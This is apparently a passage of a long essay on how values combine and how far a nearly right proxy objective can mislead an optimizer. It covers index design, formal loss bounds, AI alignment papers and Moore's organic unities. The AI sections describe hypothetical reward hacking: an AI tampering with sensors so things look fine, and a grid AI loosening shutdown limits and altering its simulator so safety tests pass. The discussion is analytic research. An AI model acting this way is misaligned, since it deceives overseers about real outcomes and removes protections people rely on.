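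Fleurbaey defends the product. An extra year is worth more to the person who lives it if it is a good year, so it should add less to the index of a poor country. People can still give poor countries priority when they compare needs across the world, but that judgement is separate from the index. Fleurbaey accepts that the minimums used as zeros need a strong justification. With σ at 1 or below, a zero should mark a condition so catastrophic that nothing else matters. People who can't read may still have rich lives, so having no formal schooling is not such a condition, and the zero for schooling should lie at a negative number of years.

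Ravallion favours a compromise, an index proposed by Satya Chakravarty in 2003. It adds up the components but gives each one diminishing returns, much like the town's sum of square roots. This avoids perfect substitution without making the value of a year of life depend on schooling or income, as a product does. But *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that, while Chakravarty's indices have more sensible tradeoffs, the UNDP's index ranks countries more sensibly.

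## The view that approximately right objectives give approximately good outcomes

No version of the Human Development Index satisfies all its critics, and any objective that people write down or teach to a machine will probably be wrong somewhere. People might naturally hope that optimizing a nearly right proxy still gives a nearly ideal result.

In one sense of "nearly", this is a theorem with a one-line proof. Let U be true utility and P the proxy, and suppose that they differ by at most ε at every feasible outcome. Call the outcome with the highest true utility b, and the one the optimizer chooses c. Then

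U(c) ≥ P(c) − ε ≥ P(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because the proxy is always within ε of true utility, and the middle step holds because c scores at least as high as b on the proxy. The loss is therefore at most 2ε. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the proxy is never off by more than 0.01, the chosen outcome is within 0.02 of the best available.

The bound holds for both substitutes and complements, however powerful the optimizer is. The condition that is hard to meet is that the error must be small at every feasible outcome. The proof uses the error at only two outcomes, and only in one direction at each, since the loss comes from rating b too low or c too high. A proxy that never rates anything too high causes a loss of at most its error at b, even if it rates everything else far too low. But the optimizer's choice depends on the proxy's errors, so a guarantee given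 in advance has to cover every feasible outcome.

Leaving out a value can violate the condition mildly or completely. In the town with square roots, a proxy without friendship is too low by the square root of friendship, which is between 0 and 3.46. Adding 1.73 to the proxy everywhere reduces the largest error to 1.73 without changing what the optimizer does. The bound on the loss is then 3.46, and the actual loss is 1.1. With logarithms, the error grows without limit as friendship approaches zero, so no ε is large enough.

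### A small weight and no weight

A proxy that is close to true utility everywhere guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when the proxy is far off in some places. Suppose true utility is Σ wᵢ ln xᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1, and an optimizer divides a budget B among equally priced attributes. The proxy has the same form but uses different weights vᵢ, which also add up to 1. If any weight is even slightly wrong, the proxy's error grows without limit as that attribute approaches zero. The loss can still be tiny, because the optimizer never reduces the attribute to that level.

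At the proxy's best budget, the last unit of money must add the same amount to the proxy score wherever it goes. This makes vᵢ/xᵢ equal for all attributes, so the optimizer spends vᵢB on attribute i. The truly best budget spends wᵢB. The loss is the difference in true utility between the two:

Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢB) − Σ wᵢ ln(vᵢB) = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/vᵢ)

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Multiplying every attribute by r adds ln r to utility, so the retained share is e^(−loss).

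Suppose there are ten attributes, each with a true weight of 0.1. If the proxy gives one of them a weight of 0.09 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, people lose only 0.06 percent of their resources. The table shows results for larger errors and for two other elasticities. In each column, the proxy has the right σ but the wrong weights.

| Weight given to one attribute | σ = 2 | σ = 1 (logarithms) | σ = 0.5 |
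|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 69% | 56% |
| 0.000001 | 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

At σ = 2, it makes little difference whether the proxy gives the attribute a tenth of its proper weight or none. With logarithms, a weight of 0.01 retains 87 percent of resources, and each further tenfold cut removes about a fifth of what is left, but a weight of zero retains nothing.

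At a weight of 0.01, people do about as well with σ = 0.5 as with logarithms, even though the goods are harder to replace, because an optimizer that treats goods as complements moves less money when their weights change. At σ = 0.5, it spends in proportion to the square root of each good's weight, so a good with an eleventh of the weight of each other good still gets almost a third as much money.

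With logarithms, the retained share depends on the ratio of each proxy weight vᵢ to the true weight wᵢ. It is a weighted geometric mean of these ratios, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. If every proxy weight is at least half of what it should be, people keep at least half of their resources. A guarantee that every proxy weight is within 0.1 of the true one would put no lower limit on the retained share, because a value with a true weight of 0.1 or less could be given a weight of zero.

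### Faces and values

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues informally that the errors in a trained AI's values would be harmless. People already have somewhat different values from one another and would probably still have them after long reflection. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on accidents in how the reflection went. "Human values" are therefore a region rather than a point, and an AI whose values fall inside it is no worse, on average, than a future that other humans control. Grace allows that this could still be a huge loss for someone who thinks a future run on their own values would be vastly better than one run on anybody else's, but that person would face the same problem if other humans were in control.

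The remaining question is how far outside that region a trained system would fall. Grace calls the distance between its values and ours d, and expects more data to reduce it. On this view, Yudkowsky's examples show only that value is lost when a component goes to zero. Human faces would be fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but programs that learn faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave it out, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, when Yudkowsky's essay appeared, and that people kept the essay's conclusion after the methods had changed.

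The logarithmic table partly supports this argument. If learning produces weights that are too small but not zero, the losses can be modest even for an essential attribute. Grace also asks critics to describe an objective that is close enough to human values for training to produce it, yet still disastrous. Grace makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its trainers want. Its real values could be almost anything, so d would be of little use.

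Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that the discrepancies could be larger than this suggests. They accept that a proxy within ε of the truth everywhere is safe, but they fear an objective that is almost perfect in situations people can easily judge and completely wrong in others. In their main example, an AI tampers with the sensors people use to observe the world, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. If training rewards whatever looks good to people, the resulting objective may give this outcome a very high score.

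They also think the comparison with faces is misleading. A face generator produces typical examples of something it has seen many times. An AI that is supposed to do better than any human has no such examples to copy, so it has to search for outcomes that score highly. When a program searches for the image that a face detector rates most highly, the result usually isn't a face. A defender of Grace can answer that face generators do well because they don't search for the most face-like image possible, and that nobody has to build systems that search this way. If so, the analogy is much more reassuring about systems that imitate than about systems that maximize.

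### Right in every town on record

A proxy can include every attribute, have almost exactly the right weights and still fail in the way Jenner and Treutlein describe. Suppose the town's true utility is the sum of the three logarithms. All the towns on record spend 12 units and have between 3 and 5 units of each good. Someone fits a straight-line proxy to them:

P = 3 ln 4 + (1.01 × health + learning + friendship − 12)/4

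For every town on record, P is within 0.08 of true utility. If the optimizer had to choose a town like these, the theorem would limit the loss to 0.16, and the actual loss would be smaller. The optimizer would raise health to 5, and residents would keep at least 97 percent of their resources.

If the optimizer can choose any split of the money, it puts all 12 units into health, because health's 1 percent advantage never shrinks. Residents are left with no learning or friendship, and their utility falls without limit. The proxy's error was small for the splits in the records but is enormous for this one, because the records didn't show how the value of friendship changes when there is hardly any left.

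### Errors too rare to find by testing

Cross and colleagues prove that average accuracy guarantees little. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and the human and the agent each value every state on the same scale from 0 to 1. Researchers train the agent until its values differ from the human's in at most a fraction β of the states, and then let it optimize. A proxy is *catastrophic* if the expected human value falls to the value of the worst state as the agent becomes more powerful, regardless of the agent's method and starting point.

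If humans regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever β is large enough to allow a wrong value for a single state. The proxy in the proof matches the human's values exactly, except that it gives the worst state a value of 1, so the agent prefers that state to all others.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction with two switches. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a collision. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1 is wrong about a quarter of the settings, and it will choose the collision. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so an agent could be right about more than 99.9999 percent of them and still choose the worst one.

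The test is somewhat safer when some states are perfect, meaning they have a value of 1. If there are k perfect states and people's values take at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about at least k + 1 states. It must downgrade every perfect state as well as promote the worst state, because any perfect state it didn't downgrade would tie with the worst state, and some optimizers would choose the perfect one.

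A low enough training error does limit the loss in a finite world. Suppose testers sample every state with a probability of at least p and find an average error of δ. The errors at the best state and the chosen state then add up to at most δ/p, so the loss is also at most δ/p. With 20 switches and equal sampling, an average error of one in a million still permits a loss of the entire scale. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.01, the average error would have to be below about one in a hundred million.

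In a continuous world, testing whether an agent's values are approximately right cannot rule out catastrophe. Cross and colleagues model the world as a box with n dimensions, one for each way it can vary, and consider only continuous values that reach both 0 and 1. Testers sample from any probability density they choose, and the agent passes if the probability that its values are off by more than α is less than β. By Theorem 5.1, for every α and β above zero, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes.

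In a one-dimensional world with uniform sampling, α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, we can build the proxy by rescaling the human's values into the range from 0.005 to 0.995, which changes none of them by more than 0.005. We then add a spike that rises to 1 at a point where human value is 0, and a second spike elsewhere that drops to 0 so that the proxy still covers the whole scale. If each spike is narrower than 0.0005, testers will land on either spike less than once in a thousand samples. But the proxy reaches 1 only at the top of the first spike, so a powerful enough optimizer will end up next to it.

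Ruling out changes in value as abrupt as the spike, which seem unnatural, makes errors easier to find when the world has few dimensions. When many things can vary at once, smooth errors can be almost as hard to find as spikes. Suppose that neither the human's values nor the agent's can change by more than 2 per unit of distance, where distance means the largest change in any one coordinate. If the agent gives a value of 1 to an interior point that humans value at 0, it must also overvalue every point in a surrounding box about half a unit wide. In a one-dimensional world one unit long, that box covers half the world, and testers would notice. In 20 dimensions, it covers (1/2)^20 of the world, or about a millionth.

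Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but acknowledge that they do not show that training is likely to produce one. They call the proxy in Theorem 5.1 "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate how likely a catastrophe is, one would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. They suggest that machine learning may favour simple functions, but simplicity depends on the choice of a reference computer, and a suitable choice can make any given function as probable or improbable as one likes.

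### Proxies that include every attribute

The third model of Cross and colleagues is closer to the town. The agent's score rises with every attribute that people care about, but the agent may trade the attributes off differently than people do. They call such an objective a *tradeoff proxy*.

The frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. By Theorem 6.1, if the possible levels of the attributes are bounded, then for every state on the frontier there is a tradeoff proxy that ranks it above all others. So the worst outcome a tradeoff proxy can lead to is the frontier state that people like least.

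Every town that spends all 12 units is on the frontier. Under the plain sum, these towns are all equally good, so no tradeoff proxy does any harm. With square roots, the worst of them spends everything on one good. Maximizing the straight-line proxy with its 1 percent bonus for health would lead to this town. The town's retained share is 33 percent, half the 67 percent that residents keep if the proxy leaves out friendship and treats health and learning alike. A proxy that includes every value can therefore do more damage than one that omits a value.

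The theorem also limits how much damage a tradeoff proxy can do. Such a proxy never wastes resources, so it can lead to the worst possible state only if that state is on the frontier, which requires an oddly shaped world. In the town, when utility rises with every good, 12 units of health and nothing else is still better than nothing at all. Cross and colleagues consider worlds that allow complete catastrophe unnatural, but they think the same of worlds in which every tradeoff proxy is safe.

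### How much a designer would have to specify

An existence proof would matter less if designers could easily rule out the bad proxies. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information that would take. In one of their examples, a company rewards an AI for reducing power cuts on an electricity grid and for passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the limits that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could patch either flaw once it knew about it, but there may be far too many possible flaws to list beforehand.

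Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the expected result is to stay above the threshold for catastrophe:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the chance that a fully capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a Kullback-Leibler divergence that compares the safety threshold with the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The product can be understood as a contingency plan. The designer has to identify a safe outcome, but that outcome may be impossible, so the designer must also identify a second, a third and so on, up to about 1/p outcomes.

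Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to describe, and that a plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D counts only the information needed to find some safe outcome, which can be much less than a full description. If the threshold is 0.5 and pursuing an arbitrary goal counts as one in a million in the formula, D is about 9 bits. A plan with a billion entries would then need roughly a gigabyte, which is manageable. For each entry to need terabytes, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of a trillion. That is conceivable, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, but it is an assumption about the world that the theorem doesn't establish.

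The theorem also assumes that rewards are statistically independent across outcomes, so that learning the value of one reveals nothing about any other. This rules out what Grace relies on, that a system can learn a general pattern from examples. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, where the agent can generalize perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. If the outcomes in each group are all attainable or all unattainable together, the plan needs as many entries as before. Real learning presumably falls between this case and the smooth generalization Grace has in mind, and the size of the bound there is unknown.

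Two further conditions are that what is valuable is independent of what is attainable, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues recommend studying a remedy that removes the second condition. An agent that keeps asking people about the outcomes it is considering doesn't need a complete plan in advance.

### Stopping short of the maximum

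All these results assume an optimizer that goes as far as it can. Marklund and colleagues also prove a result about weaker optimizers, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the policies that do best without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want, such as those of the robot that falls over and lies there. The agent then maximizes its proxy score minus a penalty for moving away from these policies. However few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of optimization that improve on the starting point, provided that some of the starting policies might turn out better than others. This is another existence result, so it doesn't identify the right level or guarantee a large gain.

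Average accuracy becomes more useful when optimization is limited. Cross and colleagues recommend considering *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and which choose at random among the options that score best. An agent that picks from the top 1 percent makes any option at most 100 times as likely as it was under random choice, so on average the proxy overrates the result by at most 100 times its average error under random choice. In the railway with 20 switches, such an agent, if wrong only about the collision, would choose it about once in 10,500 tries, while a maximizer would choose it every time. However, the agent usually misses the best option.

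Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, across a wide range of environments, optimizing an imperfect proxy past a critical point often lowers true performance. This is a reason to stop early, but someone who doesn't know the true reward may not notice when the critical point has passed.

### Which kind of "approximately"

Grace could accept all these theorems and still be right about trained systems, because none of them shows what errors training produces. For a powerful maximizer, though, the optimistic view holds only if the proxy doesn't greatly overrate any outcome the maximizer can reach, so accuracy on typical cases isn't enough. Accuracy on average can be enough for a system that only imitates people or optimizes mildly.

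Pessimists need a reason to expect that real proxies will greatly overrate some outcomes that a search will find. Showing that a disastrous proxy could pass the test is not enough. Sensor tampering gives them such a reason, because a proxy trained on human approval systematically overrates whatever looks better than it is. A randomly placed spike in the proxy's score is a much weaker reason, since nothing suggests that training would put one at the worst outcome.

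How accurate a proxy must be about a neglected attribute depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 2, a proxy can omit one of ten equal goods and still be approximately right. At σ = 1 or below, the proxy must reflect that the good becomes more valuable as it runs out, and this has to be learned from a world in which the good may never have been scarce.

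## The view that wholes have value beyond their parts

In the cases discussed so far, goods differ in how well they replace one another, but more of a good never makes things worse. Some philosophers think values combine in stranger ways. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called wholes whose value differs from that sum "organic".

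His example is the awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little or perhaps no value if nobody is aware of it. Awareness doesn't seem to have much value by itself either, because some experiences of things that are neither good nor bad are worth almost nothing. Yet being aware of something beautiful has great value. Suppose that looking at a blank wall is worth 1, the wall is worth 0, and a painting in a locked room is worth 1. If values added up, looking at the painting would be worth 2. If it is worth 50 instead, losing either the painting or the awareness of it reduces the value by 49.

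This is the best support that organic unities give the fragility thesis. Moore is certain that two good things can form a whole with "immensely greater" value than their sum. He is equally certain that two bad things can form a whole worse than their sum, and he thinks it possible, though more doubtful, that adding something bad to a good whole improves it. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives everyday parallels. A knife and fork are much more useful together than apart, but tasty ingredients can combine into a disgusting dish that might improve if the cook left one out.

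Moore also distinguishes the parts of a good thing from the means to it. Clinics are a means to health, so if people could stay healthy without them, closing them would do no harm to their health. But awareness of a painting is part of enjoying the sight of it, and nobody could have that enjoyment without the awareness, whatever the laws of nature were. The awareness is therefore irreplaceable within that good. It may still not be an essential attribute in the earlier sense, because some other good might be worth just as much as the one people lost.

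The principle also allows something to be necessary for all value without being the only source of it. According to Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that a world without pleasure would have no value, so pleasure must be the only thing good in itself. Moore replied that this doesn't follow. If pleasure alone is worth 1, poetry that nobody enjoys is worth 0, and enjoyed poetry is worth 10, then removing the pleasure leaves no value, yet pleasure alone has only a tenth of the value of enjoyed poetry. Hurka finds a similar view in John Stuart Mill, for whom reading poetry without pleasure has no value but enjoying poetry is better than getting equal pleasure from pushpin, a simple game.

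### Where the extra value belongs

Suppose two goods are worth 5 each on their own and 15 together. Hurka explains two ways to account for the extra 5. Moore held that parts keep their values wherever they are, so the extra value belongs to the whole. The alternative is that the parts change in value when they come together.

| | Together | After b is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's account | a = 5, b = 5, the whole as such = 5 | a = 5 |
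| Changing values | a = 10, b = 5 | a = 5 |
| Total on either account | 15 | 5 |

Removing b lowers the total value by 10 on either account. On Moore's account, 5 of this was b's own value and 5 belonged to the combination. On the other account, b's own 5 is lost and a's value falls by the 5 it had gained. Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, shows that the two interpretations can always give the same overall value, even though they differ on what intrinsic value is.

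Neither account gives each good a fixed share of the total equal to what people would lose without it. Removing *a* also lowers the total by 10, so the two losses add up to 20, although the total was only 15. This is a problem for the view that leaving out a value lowers the total only by that value's share, since each good's share would have to be 10.

Philosophers still disagree about which account is right. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, appeals to a link between values and reasons to argue that even intrinsic value can change with context. Brown (2007), in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, claims that the same link supports Moore's view and that Dancy's posits more values than necessary. The dispute does not affect how much value is lost when one value is left out.

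A more practical problem is that value can depend on how the parts are related. Hurka takes up Derek Parfit's example of a person who spends a lifetime working to preserve Venice. Hurka thinks the situation is better if this work helps save the city than if Venice survives for unrelated reasons. The work and the surviving city are the same in both cases, so an objective that counted only those two things would rate the cases equally. Similarly, a council might track how many hours residents volunteer and how many local problems get solved. If it hired professionals to solve the problems and gave the volunteers pointless tasks, neither number would fall, but the residents would lose the satisfaction of being useful.

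### When removing a part costs little, or helps

Moore applied his principle to punishment. Hurka explains that Moore thought vice and pain in the same person's life could be good as a combination, although each is bad in itself. Suppose a crime counts as −10, the criminal's pain as −5, and the fit between them as +8. The total is −7 with the punishment and −10 without it, so sparing the criminal the pain makes things worse by 3. A world with neither the crime nor the punishment would still be better than either outcome.

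Hurka thinks Moore's account sometimes describes such views best, and gives retribution as an example. If the pain's own value changed instead, it would become +3, making the pain good. But people who believe a punishment is deserved may still regret the pain, and their regret is easier to understand if the pain remains bad.

Malicious pleasure is the opposite case. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, imagines that John is pleased at Mary's pain. To illustrate Moore's account, he gives John's being pleased a value of +5 and the combination as such a value of −15, so the malicious pleasure is worth −10 in total. If Mary's pain itself counts as −20, the situation is worth −30 while John enjoys it and −20 once he stops. An objective that counted only pleasure would score his enjoyment as an improvement.

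A whole can also be worth less than the sum of its parts, even if none of the parts is bad. Suppose looking at a painting is worth 5, and so is looking at an identical copy, but looking at both in succession is worth only 7. Losing the copy then reduces the total value by 2.

| Part removed | Value of the part alone | Total with it | Total without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two goods that enhance each other | 5 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
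| A second look at the same painting | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Deserved pain | −5 | −7 | −10 | 3 |
| Pleasure at another's pain | 5 | −30 | −20 | −10 (a gain) |

Values fail to add up in every row, but only the top row looks anything like fragility.

Compassion shows how a good can depend on something bad. Moore held that a person's pain and another person's compassion for it always have negative value together. If the pain counts as −10 and the compassion as +4, the total is −6. Ending the pain would also end the compassion and raise the total to 0. Moore used this point against the argument that God permits suffering so that people can respond to it with compassion. The example also shows the danger of leaving suffering out of an objective, since an official told only to maximize compassion would have a reason to keep people suffering.

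Hurka would generalize Moore's claim to hold that no attitude is ever worth as much as its object. W. D. Ross, by contrast, gave virtue infinite value compared with all other goods, as Hurka reports. On Ross's view, no amount of pleasure or knowledge could make up for losing all virtue. That loss would be catastrophic even if virtue's value didn't depend on any other good, so value can be fragile without organic unities.

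### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often test whether something matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that respect. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, calls these contrast arguments. In an example from James Rachels, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same but finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. Most people think the two men behave equally badly, and Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die.

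Kagan objects that such arguments assume each factor makes a separate contribution that is added to the rest. Without that assumption, a factor may make no difference in one case and a large difference in another. Someone could agree with Rachels about the cousins and still think it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient than to stop treatment. Conversely, even if killing is usually much worse than letting die, the difference may disappear when someone is defending themselves against a murderer.

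Multiplying health, learning and friendship together illustrates the same point with numbers. The table shows how much the town loses if friendship falls from 4 units to none while the other goods stay the same.

| Health and learning | Loss under the sum | Loss under the product |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 and 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 0 |

If the values are multiplied together, someone who tested friendship in a town without learning would conclude that it didn't matter, while someone who tested it in the balanced town would conclude that nothing matters without it. Both would be right about the town they tested, but it would be a mistake to generalize from either result to the other towns.

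Thought experiments that remove one value from an ideal future are contrast arguments too. They can show that the value matters in an otherwise ideal future, and perhaps how much, but not how much it matters in a world that already lacks several other things. Moore's own method has the opposite limitation. He judged whether something is good in itself by imagining a universe that contained nothing else. By his own principle, that judgment doesn't show how much the thing would add to a universe with other goods.

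### Balance between different goods

Organic unities don't settle whether one good can compensate for another. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, discusses theories, defended by Parfit, Susan Wolf and Kagan among others, on which what is good for a person is a whole that combines something subjective, such as pleasure, with something objective, such as knowledge. A great deal depends on whether either half has a little value by itself or none at all. Let p be pleasure and k knowledge, and compare

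U = p + k + pk and U = pk

Under both formulas, pleasure and knowledge are worth more together than apart. With 10 units of each, the formula on the left gives 120, which a person with no knowledge could match with 120 units of pleasure. The formula on the right gives 100, which no amount of pleasure can match without knowledge. So pleasure and knowledge can form an organic unity without either being essential.

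The loss can still be large when neither good is essential. Suppose a person has 20 units of resources, each of which buys one unit of pleasure or knowledge. Under the formula on the left, spending everything on pleasure gives a value of 20 instead of 120, and the retained share is 36 percent. With 200 units, the retained share falls to 13 percent. The extra value from combining the goods grows faster than the budget, so when one good is left out, rich people lose the equivalent of a larger share of their resources than poor people do. Under CES utility, the retained share is the same at every budget.

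Hurka (1987), in *The Well-Rounded Life*, uses the economist's indifference curves to describe the value of balance. Each curve joins equally good combinations of two goods, such as knowledge and achievement. A straight line means only the total matters. A curve that bends towards the origin means a balanced life is better than a one-sided life with the same total. The slope at any point is the marginal rate of substitution, and σ describes how sharply the curve bends.

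A preference for balance doesn't require everyone to divide their time equally. Suppose a woman has 12 units of time. Each unit gives her 2 units of knowledge if she spends it on study, or 1 unit of achievement if she spends it on practical projects. She gives the two goods equal weight. The table shows her best life for different values of σ, and the retained share if she only studies.

| σ | Time spent on study | Knowledge and achievement | Retained share with study alone |
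|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 12 | 24 and 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 8 | 16 and 4 | 67% |
| 1 | 6 | 12 and 6 | 0% |
| 0 | 4 | 8 and 8 | 0% |

At σ = 2, she specializes in what she does well but doesn't abandon the other good. As σ approaches 0, she spends most of her time on what she does badly, because only the scarcer good counts. Hurka's own argument combines the value of balance with its practical effects, since pursuing several goods can help or hinder a person in each of them. He concludes that the best life for most people involves moderate specialization.

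That conclusion leaves open how bad it would be to have only one good. If σ were 1 and the woman gave knowledge twice the weight of achievement, she would choose the same 16 units of knowledge and 4 of achievement as at σ = 2, but giving up practical projects would now reduce the value of her life to zero.

A preference for balance also does not show that knowledge and achievement form an organic unity. At σ = 2, her preferences fit the sum √knowledge + √achievement, in which each good contributes separately. But in this sum, 16 pieces of knowledge, each worth 1 alone, are worth only 4 together. So whether there is an organic unity depends on whether we count the two goods or the individual pieces of knowledge as the parts.

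### Describing the parts more finely

Atomists, who hold that the value of a whole is always the sum of the values of its parts, can use this dependence to answer Moore. Zimmerman argues that many supposed unities disappear once we choose the right bearers of value. Malicious pleasure seemed puzzling because John's pleasure was good but his pleasure at Mary's pain was bad. Zimmerman answers that the bare fact that John is pleased is too unspecific to have any value, even a neutral one, since it could be part of an innocent pleasure or a malicious one. The more specific fact that he is pleased at Mary's pain is worth −10, and his being pleased does not contribute a separate +5.

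Describing a state more specifically can lead to counting the same value twice. Suppose John is also sitting down. His being pleased at Mary's pain is worth −10, and so is his being pleased at her pain while sitting, but together they aren't worth −20. Zimmerman therefore counts only *basic* values. A state has basic value if it has a value and none of its parts does, so John's malicious pleasure counts once.

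Noah Lemos, who accepts organic unities, objects that we surely ought to prefer John's being pleased to Jane's being in pain, even without knowing more about either. If so, these unspecific states must have values after all. Zimmerman replies that we prefer John's being pleased only for the sake of the more specific state behind it, whatever that is. This reply works well under a simple hedonism that counts every pleasure as good, but less well if the pleasure might be malicious, since the more specific state could then be worse than Jane's pain.

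Compassion is harder for Zimmerman to explain, because he now accepts that the compassionate person's own pain is bad and so can't say that it has no value. He suggests that compassion has another part, the fact that the person feels an appropriate emotion, and that this may be good enough to outweigh the pain. If the pain is worth −5 and the appropriateness +8, the total is +3, and the parts account for all the value of the whole. He admits that he has no argument that the values balance in this way, but he knows of no good reason to deny it. He concludes only that Moore was wrong to call organic unities certain.

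Zimmerman also doubts that much depends on the debate, because both sides usually agree about how good the wholes are. He is right that the debate doesn't change the size of a loss. If two goods are worth 15 together and 5 each alone, removing one loses 10, however we describe the parts. But the debate does matter to someone writing an objective, who has to decide what to list. If Zimmerman is right, "pleasure" is the wrong entry, and the list needs more specific ones such as innocent pleasure or the enjoyment of something beautiful.

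We can write any pattern of values as a sum if the entries are specific enough. For a and b, we can use one entry of 5 for having a, another for having b, and a third for having both. Ten attributes, each present or absent, have 1,023 non-empty combinations. If we give each combination its own entry, we can reproduce any total for any selection of the ten, with zero for having none. Removing one attribute deletes 512 of these entries. Even if value is a sum at this level of detail, the loss could be tiny or nearly total, and if the deleted entries added up to a negative number, removing the attribute would increase the total.

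## Why present tradeoffs do not show the value of having none

Dividing a good life into parts leaves open how much people lose when one part is missing. The obvious evidence is what people give up for that part today. They pay higher rents to live near their friends, turn down better jobs to keep their weekends free, and buy less of a thing when its price rises. Economists can use such choices to estimate the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good a person would give up for a little more of another.

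People's present tradeoffs involve small changes from what they already have, while leaving out a value can put them in a situation none of them has ever experienced. Several different preferences fit the same observed tradeoffs, and more observations of the same kind don't help distinguish between them. Economists call this an *identification problem*.

Suppose a family spends $1,000 a week, $100 on seeing friends and $900 on everything else. The table uses four CES functions that all fit this budget and have the same marginal rate of substitution at that point. It shows how much more the family would have to spend on other things to be as well off as before after losing some of its friendship.

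| Friendship lost | σ = ∞ | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.01 | $1.01 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $10.29 | $10.60 | $11.25 |
| 50% | $50 | $60 | $72 | $113 |
| 90% | $90 | $142 | $262 | No amount |
| 100% | $100 | $211 | No amount | No amount |

If friendship falls by 1 percent, the four answers are about a cent apart. If it falls by 10 percent, they differ by at most $1.25, and few families could judge their own preferences that finely in a survey. But under the CES formula, if friendship disappeared and nothing replaced it, the family would lose anywhere from a tenth of its utility to all of it.

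An economist can learn more from how the family responds when prices change. If seeing friends became 10 percent more expensive, the family would cut friendship relative to other goods by about 17 percent at σ = 2, 9 percent at σ = 1 and 5 percent at σ = 0.5. These differences are large enough to measure. But the responses determine the bottom row of the table only if σ stays the same as friendship falls to zero, and the economist has not observed whether it does.

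### A minimum that shopping does not reveal

Food is a good for which σ surely changes. A family that eats well can trade better meals for other pleasures, but nobody can trade away the last meal. The Stone-Geary function, named after the economists Richard Stone and Roy Geary, allows for this by counting only what people have above a subsistence minimum m:

U = (1−b) ln x + b ln(y − m)

Here y is food, x is everything else and b is a weight between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution is no longer constant. It works out as

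σ = 1 − (1−b) · m/y

When food is plentiful, m/y is small and σ is close to 1. As y falls towards the minimum, σ falls towards b.

Replacing √y with √(y − m) makes the same change to a sum of square roots. The next table assumes the family spends $100 a week on food and would starve on less than a tenth of what it now eats. All three functions fit its present budget, and the entries again show how much extra spending on other things would make up for the loss.

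| | Square roots, no minimum | Square roots with a minimum | Stone-Geary |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ today | 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 90% of food left | $10.29 | $10.32 | $10.66 |
| 50% left | $60 | $61 | $76 |
| 20% left | $114 | $124 | $221 |
| 10% left | $142 | $189 | No amount |
| None left | $211 | No amount | No amount |

The middle column is the worrying one. An economist who estimated σ at 1.8 and put it into the formula for an omitted good would conclude that the family would be as well off without food as with 88 percent of its resources. Even someone who saw the family lose half its food would find little wrong with that estimate, since the compensation is within $2 of what the square roots without a minimum imply. The elasticity is still about 1.6 at that point, but it drops to 1.0 when a fifth of the food is left and to zero at the minimum.

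Averages across people make the minimum harder to see. *Nature as an Asset*, a chapter of the Dasgupta Review on the economics of biodiversity, points out that the same piece of nature can be a luxury for some people and a necessity for others. A watershed may be a holiday destination for eco-tourists and the main source of water for farmers downstream. An elasticity estimated mostly from the tourists' spending would be a poor guide to what the farmers would lose without the watershed.

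A local estimate can also make the loss look too large. Suppose that σ between friendship and other goods appears to be 0.59, so that plain CES utility makes friendship essential. If the family also gets free companionship from colleagues and neighbours, equal to a fifth of what it buys, the same estimate is compatible with a finite loss. In one such function, a family living on $1,000 a week would need $1,800 a week of extra spending to make up for losing all the friendship it now pays for.

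### Water and diamonds

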